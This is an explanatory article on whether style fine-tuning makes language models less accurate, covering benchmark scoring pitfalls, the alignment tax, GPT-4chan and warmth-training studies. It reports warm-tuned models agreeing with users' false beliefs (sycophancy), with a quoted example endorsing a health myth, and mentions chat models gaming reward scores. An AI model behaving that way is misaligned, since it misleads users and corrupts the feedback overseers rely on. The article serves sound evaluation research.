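# Does fine-tuning a language model on a narrow style make it less accurate? Factuality benchmarks, forgetting and the alignment tax

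## Style training, factuality tests and the alignment tax explained

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that already works, usually on a small set of texts and for a particular purpose. People often use it to change how a model writes. For example, someone might take an open chat model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and train it on a few thousand answers in the voice of a warm friend or a Victorian essayist. The model then writes in that voice, but its owner may wonder whether it still answers factual questions as accurately as before, such as what the boiling point of ethanol is or whether two medicines are safe together.

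The model's owner meant to change only its style, but the training adjusted the same network that produces its facts, because a model has no separate part for style.

### How a chat model gets its knowledge and its manners

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers train it on large amounts of web pages, books and code. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Most of the model's information about ethanol comes from this stage. The pretrained model is not yet an assistant, and it may extend the pattern of a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a pretrained model that follows "What is the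 capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

Instruction tuning turns this text-continuer into something that answers. Developers show it requests paired with good replies, in a chat format that marks who is speaking. The method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the tokens of example texts. For a prompt $x$ and an example reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT lowers the cross-entropy loss

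$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Pretraining uses the same loss. The differences, as Lambert sets them out, lie in the data, in smaller steps (a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower) and in the usual practice of counting only the reply's tokens, so that the model learns to answer and does not learn to imitate users.

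The owner of the 8-billion-parameter model applies the same loss to a new set of replies. An instruction-tuned model already assigns high probability to most of the tokens in a plain factual sentence, so they add little to the loss, while unfamiliar turns of phrase add a lot. This is presumably why a few thousand examples can be enough to change a model's voice. But the loss has no term for truth. If the essayist gives the wrong boiling point, training makes that error more probable, just as it does his semicolons. The loss also has no term for subjects the corpus leaves out, such as organic chemistry.

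Full fine-tuning lets every parameter move, which takes a good deal of memory even for a small model. A cheaper method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trained correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers, under 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from an exact copy of the initial model (the instruction-tuned model before the fine-tuning in question), and the owner can restore that model later by deleting the correction. Keeping $W$ fixed does not by itself protect the model's knowledge, because the model computes with the sum $W'$, and LoRA restricts the correction's form but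 not its size.

### Measuring drift, and holding a model near its starting point

Whether a tuned model has moved a little or a lot is a question about probabilities, and the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the initial model, asked for the capital of Australia, assigns a probability of 0.9 to Canberra and 0.1 to Sydney, and the tuned model assigns 0.6 and 0.4. With the tuned model as $P$ and natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.31. With the roles reversed, it is about 0.23. Because the value depends on the direction, "distance" is a slightly loose word for it.

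Now suppose the tuned model opens 90 per cent of its answers with "Oh", where the initial model did so 1 per cent of the time. Counting only whether an answer opens that way, the divergence is about 3.8, twelve times as large, though no fact has changed. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, whether the change is in style or in substance. A style far from the model's usual one will therefore produce a large divergence whether or not its answers about geography become less accurate.

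KL divergence has a working role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that gave early commercial chatbots much of their manner. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the gap between two scores predicts which of the two a person would choose. The chat model then writes answers of its own, and training shifts it towards answers with high scores. In Lambert's simplified form, the aim is to maximise

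$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a saved copy from the start of this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the copy. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a chat model that chases its scores without restraint can end up with text that scores well and serves nobody.

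Plain SFT has no penalty for moving away from the initial model, which is only the starting point for training. Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the corpus's distribution to the model's, so training pulls the model towards the corpus.

### Three kinds of style corpus

A narrow stylistic corpus is a training set chosen or rewritten for its writing style, with little variety in voice. The risk to accuracy depends on what the corpus contains and where it comes from.

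One source of style training data is raw text by an author or a community, such as collected essays or ten years of forum posts. This text contains the writers' beliefs as well as their style. An essayist of 1850 may write beautifully but believe that foul air causes cholera, and fine-tuning on the essays trains the model to reproduce both the style and the belief. Most raw text also isn't written as answers to questions, so a model trained on it may become somewhat less likely to answer them.

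Style training data can be made by taking ordinary questions and replies and having a person or a model rewrite each reply in a new tone. The content is supposed to stay fixed, but it can change. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply recommends going through the slides a few times, getting some sleep and not overthinking it. The warm one recommends a single practice run, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and then rest. Lambert presents the pair as a difference in tone, but the advice differs too. A rewriter who softens a correction, or drops a caveat because it sounds cold, also changes the content in a way that is easy to miss, and the model learns the softened version.

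Models are also routinely trained on answers that a stronger model wrote from scratch, which is called distillation. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for turning pretrained models into assistants, begins with about a million mostly synthetic examples, drawn from models that include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The facts in such answers may be excellent, but a very large model can answer an obscure question from knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter model does not have. Training the small model to reproduce the answer may teach it the fact, but may also teach it to produce confident, specific sentences on subjects where it lacks knowledge. The small model also picks up the other model's habits of length and reasoning.

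These sources overlap in practice. Often a model rewrites the answers, and it is usually not the model being trained. The rewritten corpus is then also off-model data (text from a different model), as opposed to self-generated data (text the model in training wrote itself). An experiment that finds a loss in performance after training on "warm" answers has to establish whether the warmth or the use of another model's text caused it.

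### What the tests ask

Researchers give a model the same test before and after tuning to see whether its accuracy drops. Five tests recur in this literature.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on which people commonly hold false beliefs, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds. A model that has learned the popular answer gets the question wrong. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) notes that TruthfulQA's makers designed it so that larger models would do worse, which makes it an odd way to measure how much a model knows. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a hallucination benchmark, a test for plausible falsehoods, and puts TriviaQA and SimpleQA in a separate group of fact-seeking tests.

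TriviaQA consists of questions that quiz enthusiasts wrote, with short answers like a name or a place. It originally came with documents to search for the answers, but researchers now commonly ask the questions without them, so the model has to answer from memory. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has over 4,000 short questions, each with a single answer that should not be open to dispute. OpenAI picked questions that the models of the time got wrong, so a small model will miss most of them. SimpleQA also counts questions the model didn't attempt separately from wrong answers.

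MMLU tests 57 school, university and professional subjects with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. In Lambert's example, the model has to pick the theorem that guarantees that a continuous function on a closed interval attains a maximum and a minimum (the extreme value theorem). MedQA takes its questions from medical licensing examinations. A typical multiple-choice question in its English part describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. Multiple-choice tests can be marked from the model's probabilities or from the text it writes, and the choice of method affects the result.

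### Knowing, stating and declining

A score on any of these tests can reflect both whether a model knows a fact and whether it states it, and style training could affect the two separately. Roughly, a model knows a fact if it consistently gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, however the question is worded. A model that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia may still write an engaging reply about the country that never mentions the capital. It may also agree with a user who insists the capital is Sydney. Agreeing with a user's false belief is called sycophancy, and the model's knowledge could be intact even though its answer is wrong.

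Askell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, list three accuracy requirements for an honest assistant: it should give correct information, be calibrated (right 80 per cent of the time when it claims 80 per cent confidence), and express its uncertainty without misleading people. They add that a model must not simply imitate what a humble and honest expert would be expected to say. This is hard to reconcile with style training, because SFT trains a model to imitate. Training on modest-sounding text can teach it to write "I'm not certain" in response to questions it can reliably answer correctly, and training on boastful text can remove the phrase from answers that need it.

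Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. After training on a confident voice, it answers all 100, getting 45 right and 55 wrong. Its accuracy over all the questions has risen from 40 to 45 per cent, but its accuracy over the questions it attempted has fallen from 57 to 45 per cent. The training may have left the model's knowledge unchanged, with the extra correct answers coming from lucky guesses, and a person relying on it is worse off because it now gives 55 wrong answers instead of 30.

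### Catastrophic forgetting

The simplest fear is that fine-tuning erases some of the model's knowledge. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on addition facts involving the number one until it had mastered them, then trained it on facts involving two. The network lost the first set as it learned the second. They called this catastrophic interference. The loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on new data is now usually called catastrophic forgetting.

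McCloskey and Cohen attributed this to the network storing both sets of facts in the same connections, so that changes made for one set disturbed the other. Nothing in the second round of training preserved the first set. The owner of the essayist model is in a similar position, but the analogy is limited. McCloskey and Cohen's network was tiny and was trained on a handful of sums, whereas a language model has billions of parameters and its training data repeats most common facts many times. How much of the old result carries over therefore has to be measured.

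### The alignment tax

People who train models to be safe or helpful have worried about the same kind of loss, which they call an alignment tax. The term covers lost capability and any other disadvantage that developers accept to make a model aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want. Some writers call it a safety tax.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the earliest recorded use of the term to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* dates the talk to April 2020, which may be when a version was published, since Christiano's own post, *AI alignment landscape*, places it at the EA Global conference of 2019. Christiano described a gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and what he gives up "if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to the writer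 Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky was concerned with development time rather than test scores. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a proposition on his explainer site Arbital, compares two projects with the same ideas and computers. One is careful enough to have a fair chance of building an aligned advanced AI, while the other takes every shortcut. According to the proposition, the careful project would need at least 50 per cent longer, or two years longer.

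In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested the general concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They ran standard evaluations on their models with and without a long prompt of sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, then compared the results. Their heading for the comparison, "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", allows for gains as well as losses.

Both senses have been in use since. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, separated them in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the labour, computing and money that alignment takes, and time-to-deployment taxes are the delay it causes. Only the performance tax bears on whether a model has become less accurate. Leike also proposed measuring this tax in computation. If the aligned model has to produce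 two answers and keep the better one to match the baseline, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100 per cent.

Most studies use something simpler, a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}; D),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests $D$, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the model before alignment training and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ the model after it. A model that falls from 68 to 65 has paid three points. A model that rises has paid a negative tax. The formula is only as good as its starting point. Sun and colleagues define theirs as the pretrained model, although the models they go on to train had already been through instruction tuning. For a style experiment the fair baseline is the initial model, because a comparison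 with the raw pretrained one would charge the new voice with every change that the chat training had made earlier.

The alignment tax is a difference in scores, and forgetting is one explanation of it. Sun and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the tax to the kind of interference McCloskey and Cohen described. They also list other possible causes, including the choice of data, badly specified objectives, a model's threshold for refusing, and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

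The formula describes the owner's problem exactly if "safe" is replaced with "style". A model that already works is trained further on a narrow set of examples, for a goal that doesn't include knowing facts about chemistry or capital cities, and the owner wants to know what it lost in the process. The two kinds of training also overlap. Lambert describes preference training, the family that includes RLHF, as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify, and much of what users recognise as an aligned assistant is its tone of voice.

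Safety training and style training differ in what counts as damage. Safety training is supposed to change some answers. A model that now refuses a question about poisons may score lower on a chemistry test, and its developers may consider that worthwhile. The owner of the essayist model wanted no answer to change in substance, so for that owner any fact the model loses while learning the new style counts as damage.

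## How benchmark scoring can hide or create a loss

A factual benchmark turns a model's output into a score in several steps, and a change in the model's style can affect nearly all of them. This can make the model appear to have lost knowledge when it hasn't, or hide a real loss.

### Marking a model that writes nothing

Option-likelihood scoring marks a multiple-choice question without having the model write any text. The tester's program puts the question in the prompt, adds one of the listed answers, and records the probability the model gives each token of that answer. It then adds the logarithms of those probabilities to get the log-probability of the whole answer. It repeats this for every option and counts the one with the highest total as the model's choice.

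Every extra token lowers the total, so a plain sum favours short options. Suppose one option has six tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, and another has twelve tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −9 and −12, and the short option wins. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, divide by length instead and pick

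$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \frac{\log p(c \mid t)}{|c|},$$

where $t$ is the preceding text and $|c|$ is the number of tokens in option $c$. Under this rule the twelve-token option wins. The model is the same in both cases.

A sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its content, so a change in style can change a benchmark score. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) includes a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Suppose a model gives a true answer that opens with "No" a total log-probability of −9.0, and a false answer −9.5. Fine-tuning on warm replies that rarely open with a flat "No" then lowers the probability of that first word from 0.4 to 0.2. That alone reduces the true answer's total to −9.7, below the false answer's, so the program records a wrong choice even if nothing the model had learned about coughing has changed.

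How much this matters depends on how the test's options are worded. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) found that false answers in HaluEval QA, a hallucination benchmark, average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. Training a model to be terse could raise its score on such a test, and training it to ramble could lower it. Muhlgay and colleagues guard against this by making the false options near-copies of the true one. For example, one false option changes the year a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu from 1985 to 1987. A new style should shift the probability of both versions by about the same amount, so the comparison between them should stay mostly the same.

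Testers now often show the model all the options and have it pick one, usually by letter. This takes most of the options' wording out of the calculation, but the choice can still depend on the order of the options or the phrasing of the question. AA-Symmetry, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model's decision stays consistent when someone moves or rewords the options or negates the question.

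Ranking options is also easier than writing an answer, which is one reason that written answers can collapse while an MMLU score stays level.

### Marking what the model writes

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes until it stops or reaches a length limit, and then a person or a program decides whether the text is right. The simplest method is string matching. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, an exact match accepts "Canberra" but rejects "That would be Canberra, my dear". A looser match accepts any reply that contains the word, including the wrong answer "It's Sydney, not Canberra". A model trained to answer in full sentences therefore loses points under exact matching, while one trained in a chatty style that mentions several cities may gain points under looser matching.

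Multiple-choice tests often use a parser, a small program that searches the reply for a pattern such as "Answer: B". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's methodology page, lists a pattern of this kind, along with a language model that checks whether two answers are equivalent. Suppose a model tuned to write like a Victorian essayist replies, "I find myself drawn to the second of these propositions". That means B, but the parser finds no letter, so the reply is marked wrong. If the initial model scores 70 per cent, and the tuned model picks the right option just as often but phrases one reply in ten in a way the parser can't read, its score falls to 63. The score also falls if a discursive reply hits the length limit before giving an answer. Testers can catch both problems by counting unreadable and unfinished replies separately, before and after the training.

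A judge, which is another language model that marks the replies, handles odd phrasing much better. Lin and colleagues made an early one, GPT-judge, by fine-tuning a version of GPT-3 (OpenAI's large model of 2020) on answers that people had labelled true or false. It agreed with human markers 90 to 96 per cent of the time on answers from models outside its training set. That is good, but a judge that agrees with people 92 per cent of the time could still move a score by up to 8 points if all its mistakes favoured the same style.

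Some evidence suggests that automatic marking may favour hedged answers. In 2022 the TruthfulQA team ran preliminary checks on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and found that automatic marking overestimated its truthfulness. They suspected that its hedging was the cause, because hedged answers in the judge model's training data had more often been true. Fine-tuning on a style corpus full of phrases like "it is difficult to say definitively" could therefore raise a model's score without making it more truthful.

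Longer answers can score lower even when the judge makes no mistakes. TruthfulQA counts an answer as false if it contains any false claim. Suppose each claim a model makes has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. A ten-claim answer then has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no errors, and a three-claim answer about 86 per cent. Training the model to make three claims instead of ten would raise its score by about 26 points without making its claims more accurate. Scoring each claim separately would give 95 per cent at either length.

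Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false so, at the extreme, a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100 per cent. They therefore also measure whether an answer is informative. The best model they tested was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. 58 per cent of its answers were truthful, but only 21 per cent were both truthful and informative. The human they tested scored 94 and 87 per cent on the same two measures.

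### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, released a model whose reputation for truthfulness came almost entirely from benchmark scoring. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available text-completion model with 6 billion parameters, on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the website 4chan. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) puts the number of posts at 134.5 million. Kilcher then used bots running the model to write over 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. According to The Gradient (2022), a magazine about AI, people downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before the hosting site, Hugging Face, removed access to it.

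Most of the argument that followed was about ethics, but Kilcher had also claimed in his video that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". His model card, *GPT-4chan*, states that the model significantly outperforms GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA.

The comparison he emphasised used TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. In the MC1 version, each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the original code takes the answer with the highest log-probability as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 0.226, equivalent to four or five options per question. One of TruthfulQA's authors pointed out in an online discussion that GPT-4chan had scored 0.225. A then-new Anthropic model scored 0.31. The same author advised using the generation task, in which the model writes its own answers, as OpenAI and DeepMind had done for several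 of their models.

GPT-4chan scored at chance level and beat GPT-J and GPT-3 only because they had scored below chance. TruthfulQA's questions target what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, popular errors that a larger model is more likely to repeat because it learns its training text better. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

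Some of this pattern could come from how the researchers built the test. They tried draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437, then wrote 380 more using what they had learned. But they had not filtered on GPT-J or its smaller relatives, and the largest of those models also did worse, by 12 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. And when they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than small ones. So the imitation explanation looks mostly right.

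Damage could also raise the score. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception picks the true option less than 22.6 per cent of the time. If further training weakens the misconception until the model can't tell the options apart, that rate rises to about 22.6 per cent. The Gradient's explanation of the result is that GPT-4chan had probably forgotten some of GPT-J's misconceptions and become more random, and that GPT-J would have scored at least as well after training on random strings.

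GPT-4chan also scored higher than GPT-J on the automatic measures for written answers, which is harder to dismiss. The Gradient offers two possible reasons. Irrelevant replies count as truthful, and a model trained on forum posts may well produce a lot of them. GPT-judge was also trained on answers that looked nothing like 4chan posts, so its scores for answers in that style may be unreliable. Both explanations are plausible but unproven. Confirming them would have required someone to read the answers and also rate how informative they were.

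Accounts differ on how seriously Kilcher meant the claim. Mellor reports that Kilcher admitted the result might come from the benchmark's shortcomings, while The Gradient's writer knew of nowhere that he had said so. In any case, the scores are not evidence that training on 4chan made the model more accurate.

### What has changed in TruthfulQA

The multiple-choice questions have another fault, which affects good models as well as bad ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 per cent without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers wrote many of the false answers as paraphrases of each other, to help in marking free text. A model that sees all the options together can therefore rule out the similar ones and pick the one that differs.

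In January 2025 the makers responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs each true answer with a single false one, so random guessing now scores 50 per cent. They chose the false answers by hand to state the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length. Old and new scores agreed closely across a range of current models. Nearly all the models did better with two options than with the full list, so the extra options had apparently not been helping them identify the true answer, and the makers concluded that past results were probably valid.

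They also reported that larger models no longer do worse. The most capable models now tend to score highest, and even pretrained models without chat training seem to improve with size. The GPT-4chan paradox therefore doesn't arise when tuning a current chat model, because a model that starts well above chance will lose points if it becomes more random.

The binary version also has a weakness, because an answer's style can help reveal whether it is true. Namjoo and colleagues gave a simple statistical classifier six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, its number of negations, its amount of hedging, its length in words, its average token length and the variety of its vocabulary. Without seeing the questions, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9 per cent of the time. It relied mostly on negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*,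 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 per cent of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues concede that this is partly natural, since the right response to a misconception is often "no".

They also released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 question pairs, on which the same classifier does little better than chance. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the flaw does not seem to distort comparisons between models much.

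TruthfulQA scores are less reliable for comparing a model with its own restyled copy, because style training changes how readily a model answers no, how much it hedges and how long its answers run, and these features separate the benchmark's true answers from its false ones. Under option-likelihood scoring, a blunt, contrarian style could raise the score and a soothing one could lower it, whether or not the model's knowledge had changed. This may have helped GPT-4chan, and the published scores can't separate this effect from forgetting. It is sensible to run the cleaned set as well and check whether the gap remains. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs*, similarly recommend refining multiple-choice testing with methods from educational testing instead of abandoning it.

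### Wrong answers and declined ones

TruthfulQA's rule rewards a model for saying nothing, and plain accuracy rewards it for guessing. AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from Artificial Analysis, is an attempt to score both habits fairly. If a model answers $C$ of $N$ questions correctly, gets $W$ wrong and declines $D$, its index is in essence

$$100 \times \frac{C - W}{N},$$

which runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, $W / (W + D)$, the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining.

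These measures can disagree sharply about the same change. The earlier example of training on a confident voice, which took a model from 40 right, 30 wrong and 30 declined to 45 right and 55 wrong, comes out like this:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 40% | 45% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | 57% | 45% |
| Truthful by TruthfulQA's rule | 70% | 45% |
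| Index (correct minus wrong) | 10 | −10 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 100% |

Someone who reported only the first row would announce an improvement.

The most accurate current models don't have the lowest hallucination rates. In results from around September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the highest accuracy, 67 per cent, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the highest index, 44, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent, and the next lowest was 12 per cent. A model that small presumably can't answer most of the questions and gets its low rate by declining them. Claude Fable 5.1 had an index of 43. If every answer counted as right, wrong or declined, it got about 24 per cent of the questions wrong and declined 9 per cent, which makes a hallucination rate of roughly 73 per cent.

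A hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning on a style has made a model lose knowledge. A model trained to sound diffident could lower its rate just by declining questions it would have answered correctly. The counts of correct, wrong and declined answers show what happened, and any of the measures can be calculated from them.

### How large a gap has to be

Even with perfect marking, a test is only a sample of the questions someone might ask. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the error due to the luck of the draw, is

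$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error for 70 per cent accuracy on 500 questions is 2.05 percentage points. When a tester compares two such scores as if they came from separate tests, both errors count, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.9 points. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 5.7 points here, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A fall from 70 to 66 per cent is therefore not enough on its own to show that the model has become less accurate.

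But the two models answered the same 500 questions, and most of the luck in the draw affected both alike. Pairing the results by question removes that shared luck. Suppose both models got 315 questions right and both got 135 wrong. These 450 questions carry no information about which model is better. Of the other 50, only the initial model got 35 right and only the tuned model got 15 right, which gives the same totals as before, 350 and 330. If the models were equally good, each of the 50 would be as likely to fall one way as the other. McNemar's test measures how lopsided the split is:

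$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(35 - 15)^2}{50} = 8,$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the two counts. Anything above 3.84 passes the 95 per cent standard. The standard error of the difference is now about 1.4 points, so the four-point loss is fairly clear, and with 50 disagreements even a gap of 2.8 points would have been enough.

How much pairing reduces the number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree. At this level of accuracy, a two-point gap needs about 4,000 questions to reach the threshold without pairing, but only about 960 with pairing if the models disagree on one question in ten. Pairing suits style tuning well because the tuned model starts as a copy of the initial one and usually still agrees with it on most questions. The tester only has to keep the result for each question as well as the total. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a collection at Stanford, has question-by-question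 MC1 results for 150 models.

Kilcher's card uses a much weaker standard, marking a difference as significant when it exceeds the standard error. Two equally good models tested on separate sets of questions would show a "significant" difference nearly half the time if that means the standard error of a single score, or about a third of the time if it means the standard error of the difference.

Pairing accounts for chance variation in the questions, but not in the training. Training again on the same examples in a different order produces a slightly different model and score, and only repeated runs show how much the scores vary. Attributing a change in score to the style also requires a neutral control, trained on the same conversations without the style.

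A re-uploaded model card for *Assistant_Pepe_70B*, by the hobbyist SicariusSicariiStuff (2026), describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned for both "shitposting" and helpfulness. It reports a score of 35.25 on the UGI benchmark's intelligence measure, against 31.37 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and presents this as support for the idea that 4chan data improves a model. The card gives no error bars, repeat runs or neutral control, so the gain might come from chance, from the rest of the training data or from further training of any kind. The hobbyist also released the version that stood out among several, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate how good the chosen model is.

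## Experiments that train a model to sound warm, cold or neutral

The most direct way to measure how a style affects accuracy is to take a fixed set of conversations, rewrite the replies in a new tone, train a model on them and compare it with the original model. Two studies did this for warmth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that warm models make more factual errors than the original models. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that training on the same kind of conversations with no change of tone can harm accuracy just as much. Both results may well be right, because the two teams trained mostly different models and scored them in different ways.

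### Making five warm models

Ibrahim and colleagues started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They sorted the conversations with keyword rules and drew equally from six groups: refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

GPT-4o then rewrote every reply as if the user's closest and most supportive friend were speaking. Its instructions were to keep all the facts, add little length, validate the user's feelings, reassure them and say "we". The team compared 50 rewrites with the originals to check that the content had not changed, but a sample this small could miss rare changes. If GPT-4o had altered the content of 2 per cent of the replies, 50 random ones would include no altered reply more than a third of the time.

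The models trained in these experiments were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. The four open models were trained using LoRA with a rank of 8 (the matrix $B$ has eight columns), a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. GPT-4o was trained using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which adjusts all the parameters.

The team trained the models for ten passes through the data but tested the copies saved after two, only about 200 updates, because warmth rose steeply until then and levelled off. They measured warmth with an automatic score that uses GPT-2 to compare how likely a text is after words like "My friend said" and after words like "The stranger said". Human raters also judged the tuned models' replies warmer. Choosing the copies by warmth was sensible, since choosing them by test scores could have exaggerated the result.

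### Errors on ordinary questions

Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and used all 125 prompts from a set they call Disinfo, which tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. They reworded the MedQA cases as questions about a relative, with phrases such as "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked each reply against a right and a wrong reference answer. On a sample of replies, GPT-4o agreed with one human marker 90 per cent of the time and with the other 86 per cent. The two humans agreed with each other 96 per cent of the time.

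After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. A regression that adjusts for the test and the model puts the average rise at 7.43 points. The initial models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, so the increases are large by comparison. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a short public summary by the same team, gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the claim a hoax, but a warm one replied that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

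The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of those averages. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports results for each model that help explain the gap. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The first three columns of figures are averages over the four free-text tests.

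| Model | Plain question | User states a false belief | User is sad and states a false belief | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | −0.3 | −5.2 | −15.1 | −8.6 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −6.8 | −6.9 | −2.1 |
| Llama-70B | −4.8 | −4.5 | −10.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-32B | −9.7 | −13.2 | −27.5 | +1.2 |
| Mistral-Small | −15.1 | −13.4 | −13.9 | 0.0 |

The team tested each model under 18 conditions, which varied the kind of personal remark and whether the user expressed a false belief. Accuracy fell by 10 points or more in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition, nearly all of them involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest drop was in Qwen-32B when the user expressed both sadness and a false belief. The headline range therefore describes the cases with large drops. For someone asking a plain question, the best single estimate of the drop is about 7 points, though it differs widely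 between models.

With about 1,600 questions per model, the sampling error on these averages is about 3 points at most, so the losses on plain questions are probably real for every model except Llama-8B. Llama-8B lost a quarter of a point, which is too little to be evidence of a real decline. This weakens the paper's claim that the pattern held across all models, at least for questions without personal context.

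### Users who are sad or mistaken

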